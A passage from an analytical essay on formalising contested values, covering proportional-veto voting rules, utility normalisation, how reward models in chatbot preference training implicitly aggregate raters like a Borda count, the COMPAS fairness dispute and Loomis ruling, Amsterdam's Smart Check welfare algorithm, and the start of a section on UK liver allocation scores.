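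The witness, however, names voters, who do not normally owe anyone an explanation of their ballots. It does not name the official who drew up the list of plans or preferred AWVC to DVC. Naming a small minority could also expose its members to pressure, though an authority could publish the rankings without names. Dong and colleagues say more work is needed on software to generate such explanations automatically and on how plausible people find them.

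### Tests on five collections of preferences

The team tested its rules on 1,048 elections. Of these, 319 came from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which people rank four AI-written answers to an ethical question. Another 60 came from a survey in which 301 people weighted the characteristics of kidney patients, and 60 more came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Nine came from surveys at real political elections, and the team generated the other 600 by computer. The table shows the number of CoVal elections in which each rule permitted at least one option of the kind described.

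| Rule | Under half of voters approve it (of 319) | A group could block it under DVC (of 319) | Some voters reject it, though another option has everyone's approval (of 175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent approval threshold | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| DVC | 52 | 0 | 154 |
| AWVC | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| AWVC, then disapproval Smith set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score above average approval cut-off | 9 | 12 | 132 |

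Most of the zeros follow from the theorems, so they add little to them. The other figures are more useful because they measure how often a rule goes wrong on preferences that resemble real ones. Simple majority approval permitted something that DVC would block in 16 per cent of the CoVal elections and in 37 of the 60 kidney elections. But the least popular option that DVC permitted was typically approved by only 8 per cent of voters in the kidney elections and 4 per cent in the political ones.

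AWVC avoided both faults everywhere and permitted about as many options as majority approval did. However, adding the disapproval Smith set left little more than one option in the kidney elections. That may suit a choice between patients, but a grid controller with only one permitted plan has no alternative when a power line fails.

### The list of options

The share of options that a group ranks above plan c depends on how many options someone put on the list. Suppose three of ten voters all prefer the same seven of the ten listed plans to c. They cannot block c under DVC, because they would have to prefer more than 70 per cent of the plans to it. An official then adds a near-copy of one of those seven plans, identical except that it keeps 51 MWh in reserve instead of 50. The three voters now prefer eight of eleven plans to c, which is 72.7 per cent, so c is blocked.

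Padding the list can also keep a plan from being blocked. If the three had preferred eight of the ten plans to c, they could have blocked c. Adding two near-copies of a plan they like less than c would reduce that share to eight of twelve, or 66.7 per cent, and c would no longer be blocked. No one's opinion changed in either case. The witness would be accurate both times, and a reader who saw only the names and rankings would have no reason to look at the list.

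Social choice theorists call resistance to such padding "independence of clones". *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lists it among the properties that designers trade off when they choose a voting rule. An approval threshold has this property because it judges each plan alone. But Dong and colleagues' theorem shows that any rule that judges each plan alone and meets their other basic conditions must be an approval threshold, which allows only no veto or a complete one. A proportional veto covers a share of the listed plans, so whoever writes the list partly controls how much the veto can block.

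The framework also allows voters to choose from a continuous range instead of a list, such as all possible values for the yearly chance of a large blackout. But the modeller still has to decide how to measure the range. Suppose it runs from 0.001 to 10 per cent and three of ten voters always prefer the stricter value. On an ordinary scale, the loosest 30 per cent of the range begins at 7 per cent, so they can veto everything above that. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has equal length, it begins at 0.63 per cent. An engineer could defend either scale, but the minority could impose a limit eleven times stricter on the logarithmic one.

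### Who votes, and what counts as approval

Dong and colleagues leave the choice of voters to whoever applies the procedure. Under DVC, a plan can pass because another voter who rejects it joins. In the example with eleven plans, three of the ten voters block plan c because they prefer eight others to it. Suppose an eleventh voter joins who also rejects c but thinks most of the other plans are worse. To block c, the three must now prefer more than 1 − 3/11 of the plans (72.7 per cent) to it. Eight of eleven only equals that share, so c passes. The team looked for a similar fault in the version that doubles everybody's veto and found it in 56 of the 60 kidney elections. AWVC does not have the fault because it counts supporters, and the new voter does not support c.

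In the Moral Machine elections, the voters were 137 countries, each with one vote regardless of population. The team excluded countries with fewer than 1,000 complete responses and fitted a statistical model to the pooled answers from each of the rest. This averaged out minority views within each country before DVC could protect them. Treating countries as voters does no harm in a test of formulas, but in a real specification for self-driving cars it would be a constitutional decision about whether people or states consent.

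Approval also needs a definition. CoVal let people flag answers as unacceptable, and Dong and colleagues assumed that each person approved every answer they left unflagged. For the kidney data, they assumed that a voter approved any patient whose weighted score was above zero. In half of the Moral Machine elections, they assumed that each country approved its favourite 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the policies. They also say that the political results may depend heavily on how the surveys collected preferences, because many people ranked only their favourite candidates. AWVC uses approvals to decide who may object and to count supporters, so treating unflagged answers differently could change which plans it permits.

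The procedure also assumes that voters are honest. The three who preferred seven of the ten plans to c could agree to claim that they preferred an eighth.

### Adding up scores instead

DVC and AWVC use only the order of each voter's preferences and her approvals, so nobody has to decide whether one person's loss is greater than another's. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, point out the same advantage in a stricter rule, under which a deployment goes ahead only if every stakeholder finds it acceptable by her own minimum standard. The rule can choose a lottery over options. Suppose one of two districts must lose power each winter, and each accepts only if it is spared at least 60 per cent of the time. No lottery works, because their chances of being spared add up to only 100 per cent. Choo and colleagues would treat this as proof that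 the list of options is inadequate and tell the designers to add a new one, such as a shared battery, so adding options is not always manipulation.

But a ranking shows little about how much is at stake. A household that would lose a ventilator and one that would miss a television programme may rank the same plans in the same order. A modeller who wants to reflect the difference may want to add up scores, and the economist John Harsanyi provided the classic argument for doing so. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024), he showed in 1955 that a weighted average of people's utilities is the only way of combining individual preferences that has certain desirable properties. The paper adds that welfare analysis on this basis may overlook how benefits are distributed.

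The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a woman is indifferent between a middling limit on blackouts and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of a strict limit and a 60 per cent chance of a loose one, her utility for the middling limit lies 40 per cent of the way up from loose to strict. Scores of 10 for strict, 4 for middling and 0 for loose describe her choices, but so do 100, 40 and 0. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that, from utility functions alone, it is therefore meaningless to claim that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka matters to Bob.

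The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism. Weymark, who had earlier formalized the objection, explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that utilitarianism requires utilities whose sizes mean something, whereas the theory of gambles only has to rank gambles. He concedes that one reply draws on a real feature of that theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not accept that it is enough. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise quantity separate from the utilities used to rank gambles. Even if that defence succeeds for one person, the modeller still has to put different people's utilities on a common scale. Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights, and public bodies sometimes choose and publish their own weights, as those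 that allocate donated organs do.

Utility normalisation is the usual way to avoid the problem. Suppose three groups of equal size score three proposed limits on blackouts, and an official then adds a fourth option of no limit.

| Group | Strict | Middle | Loose | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 4 | −16 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | −8 |

Before the official adds None, the raw sums are 10 for Strict, 8 for Middle and 6 for Loose, so Strict wins. But the units are arbitrary, and if group C multiplied its scores by ten, Loose would win with 24. A common remedy is to rescale each group's scores so its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Loose then wins with 2.00, against 1.65 for Middle and 1.00 for Strict.

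If we include None and rescale again, the scales for groups B and C stretch, because None is far worse for them than any other option. Group B's scores used to run from 0 to 4 and now run from −16 to 4, so the gap between Strict and Loose shrinks from the whole scale to a fifth of it. The same happens to group C, while group A's scale stays as it was. Strict now wins with 2.60, against 2.25 for Middle, 2.00 for Loose and 0 for None. Adding None reversed the order of the other three, even though nobody favoured it or changed a score.

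*Statistical normalization methods* argues for using variance instead, which means dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation so that everyone's scores have the same spread. It argues that this most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Rescaling from 0 to 1 uses only a person's best and worst options, so one extreme option can reduce their influence on all the others, whereas variance takes every option into account.

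Normalizing by variance still makes the result depend on which options are listed. If each option on the list counts equally, dividing by the standard deviation gives Strict 2.43, Middle 3.96 and Loose 4.80 without None. Adding None changes these totals to 2.44, 1.60 and 1.00, with None at −4.00, so the winner again changes from Loose to Strict. Adding exact copies of an option can also change the standard deviation, though it doesn't change the best and worst scores.

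*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay describing joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on normalisation, suggests that a cleverer formula will not solve this. It states that if a normalisation method leads to outcomes nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and gives no single party all the power, then irrelevant options can change its result and people can sometimes gain by lying. The modeller can still publish the scores, the list and the method. Group B could then show that it lost the loose limit because of a proposal nobody wanted, and could ask a regulator whether None should have been on the list.

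### Can designers leave these choices to the machine?

One response is to have an AI system work out society's values itself. Seth Baum (2020) considers two versions of this idea: "bottom-up ethics", in which a system learns its ethics from people, and "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. He argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for the system to find, and that designers must decide at the outset on standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). Before a system can ask the public how to combine people's views, someone must decide who belongs to the public and what counts as an answer.

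Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions "merely relocates" the moral work of weighing reasons, often opaquely, rather than replacing it.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others at certain stages of building an AI system. They want the public to set those weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that technical arguments cannot override the public's decision. But someone has to choose the council. Elections raise the same problem, because a vote cannot determine who may vote in it. Democracies address this by setting out who may vote and how votes are counted in laws that a parliament can amend. The voters, list and method behind a safety specification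 could be set in amendable laws too.

### The voting rule inside preference training

AI developers already combine the opinions of many people, without calling it a vote, when they train chatbots on human feedback. The reward model, which predicts the raters' preferences, usually takes a form known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a single score r and assumes:

P(a person prefers a to b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

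An answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to one with an equal score, and a 73 per cent chance if it leads by one point. The formula has no term for who is judging, so if raters disagree because they have different values, training has to merge their judgements into one score for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that these merged scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point from each voter for every other option that voter ranks below it.

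Suppose six raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and four rank them Y, Z, X. Six of the ten prefer X to both Y and Z, so X would win any majority vote. The Borda count, which awards two points for each first place and one for each second, gives X 12 points, Y 14 and Z 4. Training that compared every pair equally often would in effect use this rule without stating it, and so teach the chatbot to favour Y. Without Z, which nobody ranks first, X beats Y by six points to four, so the result also depends on which answers are compared.

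Y may well be the better choice, since no rater puts it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, which some people would want from a chatbot. Even so, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) criticises the usual account of reward learning for treating the reconciling of raters' preferences as "a technical detail rather than a choice of aggregation rule".

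Steingrüber and Baum would disagree with part of this criticism. They argue that feedback training is a way to put norms into a system, not a way to decide what the norms should be, so a developer could combine it with either democratic or expert judgement. They are right about who supplies the ratings, but even if a citizens' assembly supplied them all, training would still merge its members' disagreements by a rule the assembly had never discussed.

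Outsiders also cannot rely on the rule being exactly the Borda count. The theorem describes an ideal case, while developers collect a limited sample of comparisons and fit a model that must generalise across many prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a result by Ge and colleagues for reward models that score each answer by adding up its features. Such a model can rank answer b above answer a even when every rater preferred a, which the Borda count never does. The voting analogy is also limited because an election has a fixed set of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce endless answers and changes as its developers collect more data.

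Checking a trained model against average opinion may not reveal that it misrepresents particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other preferring option A. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall average of 50 per cent.

Developers could choose the rule deliberately, because the loss function, the formula that training minimises, determines how a reward model combines raters' conflicting preferences. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) construct loss functions that correspond to different classical voting rules and work out which desirable properties each has. A developer who used this method would have to choose a named voting rule, and could publish it with the list of raters and the prompts they judged.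 The six raters who preferred X could then find out which rule had produced Y and argue for another.

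## COMPAS: a dispute over which definition of fairness to use

Raters can object to the voting rule inside a reward model only if they know which rule it is. The journalists who started the dispute over COMPAS could not see its formula, which is a trade secret. COMPAS is an American score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the journalists compared thousands of scores with what the defendants went on to do, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Its maker answered that a high score meant the same for black and white defendants. Both sides had figures to support them, and researchers soon proved that the two sides' definitions of fairness normally conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other.

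Each side's idea of fairness in the COMPAS dispute is a condition that a computer can check, such as "the false positive rate must be the same for both groups". COMPAS makes predictions and is not a safety specification, but the dispute is a rare case in which the public argued about which formal definition of a contested value to use.

### What the score is for

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a private company, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the software uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to give three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The scores reflect how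 people with similar records have behaved, and a score of 8 does not mean that this defendant has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

By 2016 several states required judges to see such scores at sentencing, and others allowed it. In 2014 Eric Holder, then the US Attorney General, warned that the scores might be bringing bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not launch a study, so ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, did one itself.

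### Two readings of the same scores

ProPublica made a public records request under Florida's strong open-records laws and got the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's journalists then kept only the people scored before trial and searched county records for their later arrests, matching names and dates of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending because Northpointe's guide used a two-year period. They treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, medium and high scores interest supervision agencies more than low ones.

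For 7,214 people they had enough information to compare the prediction with the outcome. The table gives the results for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Had a higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
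| Had a new arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on COMPAS's errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low score.

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, reanalysed the data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company relied on the last row of the table. Defendants with a higher-risk score have about a 60 per cent chance of a new arrest whatever their race, and if anything the chance is slightly higher for black defendants. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova calls this condition predictive parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), she also reports that other academics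 had defended COMPAS on the closely related ground of calibration, which requires each individual score to mean the same for both groups.

Some critics objected to ProPublica's cut-off and wanted to count only scores above 7 as high risk. Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates remained at that cut-off too, and then showed that it was unavoidable.

### Why both conditions cannot hold

Her proof depends on an identity that links four numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. The precision, PPV (for "positive predictive value"), is the share of people with a high-risk score who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk score, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk score. For any group and any cut-off:

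FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first fraction in the formula is the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender. Multiplying it by (1 − FNR) gives the number of correctly flagged reoffenders for each non-reoffender. The middle fraction is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying by it as well gives the number of wrong flags for each non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

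Suppose two groups have 3,000 people each, and the tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend and the tool correctly flags 975 of them. A precision of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so the tool also wrongly flags 650 of the 1,500 people who don't reoffend, or 43 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 1,200 people reoffend and the tool correctly flags 780 of them. It also wrongly flags 520 of the 1,800 who don't reoffend, or 29 per cent. Since precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the 14-point gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the base rates.

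Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any cut-off. They set three conditions. Within each group, people with a score of, say, 30 per cent should reoffend 30 per cent of the time. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three only if it predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. Even a score that approximately meets the conditions must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to a judge's intuitive estimates of risk as well as to software.

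### What each choice costs

When the base rates differ, someone has to decide which condition to give up. Chouldechova lists three ways to adjust a tool, and the example of the two imaginary groups shows the drawbacks of each.

If the tool keeps its precision at 0.6 in both groups and also has equal false positive rates of 29 per cent, it can wrongly flag only 433 people in the first group instead of 650. Its correct flags then fall from 975 to 650, and it misses 850 of the 1,500 reoffenders instead of 525. The people whom the missed reoffenders go on to harm may well live in the same neighbourhoods. Chouldechova estimates that in the Broward data, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants in this way would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70 per cent.

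If the tool keeps precision and false negative rates equal across the groups, innocent people in the first group face a higher false positive rate, as in the original example.

A third kind of tool would make each error equally often in both groups, for instance by missing 35 per cent of reoffenders and wrongly flagging 35 per cent of everyone else. A high-risk score would then mean a 65 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and a 55 per cent chance in the second. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal precision may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that this can be done by using a different cut-off for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which many people would call unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if a score means different things in different groups, decision-makers have an incentive to take a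 person's group into account when they read it.

Which error matters most depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a high-risk score and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk score added a year to a sentence, then at the Broward error rates black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. But some agencies use risk scores to choose whom to help. If a high score brought a place in a drug treatment programme, a mistakenly low score would be the more harmful error, and white defendants who went on to reoffend would miss out more often than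 black defendants who did.

The cut-off for labelling someone high risk is a separate value choice. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If the ratio is 2.6, the policy that minimises expected harm is to flag anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 28 per cent; if it is 15, the cut-off is about 6 per cent. Few people would call someone with a 94 per cent chance of staying out of trouble "high risk". That is a reason to question the estimates, which people can do only if the estimates are disclosed.

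The theorems were useful because companies, counties and their critics now have to say which kind of fairness they mean, whereas before they could promise or demand a score that was fair in every sense. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a definition, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. But defendants in Broward County were already being scored in a way that roughly met one definition and not another. Their scores meant roughly the same thing for both races, while the errors fell unequally, whether or not anyone had decided that they should.

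### A secret formula in court

ProPublica could audit the results without the formula, but a defendant who wants to challenge his own score is in a weaker position, as the case of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin shows. The state accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's pre-sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to decide whether an offender went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed two sentences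 totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose workings Northpointe kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. But it held that Loomis could check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions with his answers (for example, that he had twelve previous arrests), and that he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

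Loomis could have corrected a mistaken arrest count, but he could not find out whether, or by how much, a particular arrest had raised his score. He said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it asked everyone the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The secrecy of the formula left this dispute unresolved, but the court approved the use of gender because it made predictions more accurate.

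The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS assessment must warn that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders, that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The court found that Loomis's judge, who said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, had given them little or no weight, and it upheld the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

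These limits have some force because they oblige the judge to explain himself, which is what Bovens asks of an accountable actor. However, the warnings only tell the judge to be careful. They give the defendant no new information and do not require the company to justify anything. The court refused a request to file a brief from Northpointe, the company that wrote the formula, and ruled without seeing the formula or hearing from the company. Justice Abrahamson, who concurred in the result, objected to the refusal in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, arguing that generalist judges need such help with technical evidence.

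Secrecy also gave Northpointe an advantage over its critics. In January 2018 an article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The company, by then called equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that this was false, because most of the 137 items measure an offender's needs and do not enter the risk score. It may well be right, but outsiders could not check. They could check ProPublica's work, because the journalists had published their data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) examined the dates on which the county had scored people and found an important error in ProPublica's two-year data. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same dataset to test how COMPAS treated Hispanic defendants, which ProPublica's main comparison had not done.

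### What the argument about metrics left out

Much of the dispute soon became too technical for most readers. Northpointe complained that one of ProPublica's models, a Cox regression, made COMPAS look less accurate because it included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the model used the most complete data the technique allowed. Hamilton (2019), a lawyer and criminologist, studied the exchange as a conflict of rhetoric and lists the choice of error measure among the two sides' strategies.

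Most of the measures were based on the assumption that a new arrest was the right thing to predict. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis, since the real concern is new crimes and many offenders are never caught. According to the FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the error rates may be misleading.

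Suppose that 60 per cent of each group reoffends, but police catch five out of six reoffenders in one group and four out of six in the other. The records will show base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, as in the worked example. The identity then makes a gap in false positive rates unavoidable, and the two sides could argue over how to share it out even though the groups reoffend at the same rate. Some of the "false positives" would be people who reoffended without being caught. No audit based on arrest records could reveal this, because every definition of fairness in the dispute takes the recorded outcome as true. The company that Passi and Barocas studied made a similar substitution when it used a credit score to define a good lead.

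The use of the score also got less attention than its error rates, though the Wisconsin court examined that use more deeply than the statisticians could. It called risk scores "a poor fit" for deciding the length of a sentence, because a sentence may also be meant to punish past conduct or deter other people, and a forecast about one person has little to do with either purpose. A score with equal error rates for every group would fit just as poorly. Selbst and colleagues want to keep the exchange of reasons, which here would include whether Loomis should spend longer in prison because of what people with similar records had done.

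One reply to this criticism is that the error rates drew people's attention, while the complaint that courts misuse forecasts had existed for years without leading to an official study. Another is that abandoning scores would not remove the problem, because human decision-makers also make unequal errors, which usually go unmeasured. Chouldechova points to a large body of research in which data-driven tools predict better than professionals do, and warns against giving up on them because of negative headlines. Both replies are sound, but they defend auditing and prediction in general. They do not show that a new arrest was the right outcome to predict, or that a sentencing hearing was the right place to use the prediction.

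### Amsterdam chooses a definition

No one announced which definition of fairness applied to defendants in Broward County, but a few years later Amsterdam chose one deliberately and recorded its reasons. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been choosing them by hand, and the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of the resulting investigations. An investigation could involve bank records, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit. The city also had strong reasons to be careful because the Dutch government had recently fallen over an algorithm that helped to accuse thousands of parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud.

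Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 characteristics of each application. None of them mentioned gender or ethnic background. Applicants were sent for investigation if their risk score exceeded 0.56. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. When the journalists filed a public records request, the city immediately supplied code and documents. Getting similar material elsewhere had taken them more than a year.

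The first version gave different answers on fairness depending on the measure. These are its results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
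| False positive rate | What share of those who needed no investigation did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate (one minus the precision), the measure behind Northpointe's defence, but harder on everyone else by the other three measures.

The city chose the false positive share. Officials argued that wrongful investigations do real harm, so each group should bear an equal share of them, and that the false discovery rate mainly measured the model's efficiency. Citizens can understand and dispute this reasoning. A critic might object that the false positive share is a percentage of everyone in a group, not just of those who had done nothing wrong. The figures imply that investigators had classed about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60 per cent of the others as worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged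 15 per cent of each group, it would meet the city's definition, but it would flag about 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch. An honest applicant might reasonably care more about the rate among people who had done nothing wrong. The labels were also open to question, because caseworkers had supplied them and the city admitted that they involved subjective judgement.

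### The clients' objections

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Eileen Guo and Gabriel Geiger for *MIT Technology Review* that the Pulitzer Center reprinted, describes how the people affected responded. City officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In response to the council's objections, the city reduced the number of variables and left out age. But after two more meetings, the members remained opposed. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They added that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the algorithm was "disproportionate".

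Their point about proportion is another example of the base-rate problem. Among 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A tool that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged only a tenth of the rest would still send investigators to 97 honest people. The city could answer that Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, and that caseworkers were already sending investigators to honest people. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group".

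The city had taken great care over how to distribute wrongful investigations fairly between groups, but the council asked whether an algorithm should be judging welfare applicants at all. No setting of the false positive share could represent a "no" to that question. In Bovens's terms, the council took part in the decision without being a forum. It could advise, and won some changes, but the city did not need its consent.

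### The pilot

The city first tried the model on past applications and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias and found the opposite pattern, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals.

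To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, as the city had intended, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as the impossibility results predict. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

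From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every application in live use. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch applicant than a non-Dutch one. Its main effect was to increase the number of investigations, which found problems at about the same rate as before. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 cut-off was too low, since investigators had classed more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but the journalists found the reversed bias harder to explain. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

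The formal definition helped because the city had said in advance what would count as unfair. Its staff could see that the model had failed, and an official who wanted to continue would have had to explain away a published measure. The caseworkers' bias had gone unnoticed until someone calculated it. But the same officials chose the definition and judged the result, and that summer's applicants had already been through the investigations. Outside checking was also limited. Privacy law kept individual records from the journalists, so the city ran their tests and gave them totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and Lighthouse Reports says the arrangement required some trust, though it saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

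The *Researchworthiness* page of the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, now marks Smart Check as out of use and names the impact assessments the city carried out. The wider debate continues in the terms the Participation Council preferred. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

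## Organ allocation scores in Britain and the United States

Amsterdam could shelve Smart Check and leave the work to its caseworkers, but a health service always has to decide who gets a donated liver, because there are never enough. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, about 700 people in Britain are waiting for one, and 69 died in one year before getting one. Britain and the United States both now use formulas to rank the people waiting. These formulas control more than COMPAS did, because a judge could ignore a COMPAS score, whereas an allocation score determines who gets the first offer.

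The United States publicly debated a new formula for allocating kidneys for about a decade before it took effect. Britain adopted its liver formula in 2018, and most of the debate came afterwards.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and doctors there gave priority to the sickest patients. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, replaced this with a national list for livers from donors who die of brain injuries, which are about half of all donated livers. The other livers still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

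The charity British Liver Trust describes three goals that the health service considered. Allocation by need gives the liver to the patient most likely to die without it. Allocation by utility gives it to the person likely to live longest afterwards. Allocation by benefit gives it to the person who would gain the most extra life from it. The same liver could go to a different person under each goal, so choosing among the goals was a value choice. The service chose benefit. On its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, NHS Blood and Transplant says it expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

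The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) turns that goal into a number. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models built from the national transplant registry. One predicts survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between them:

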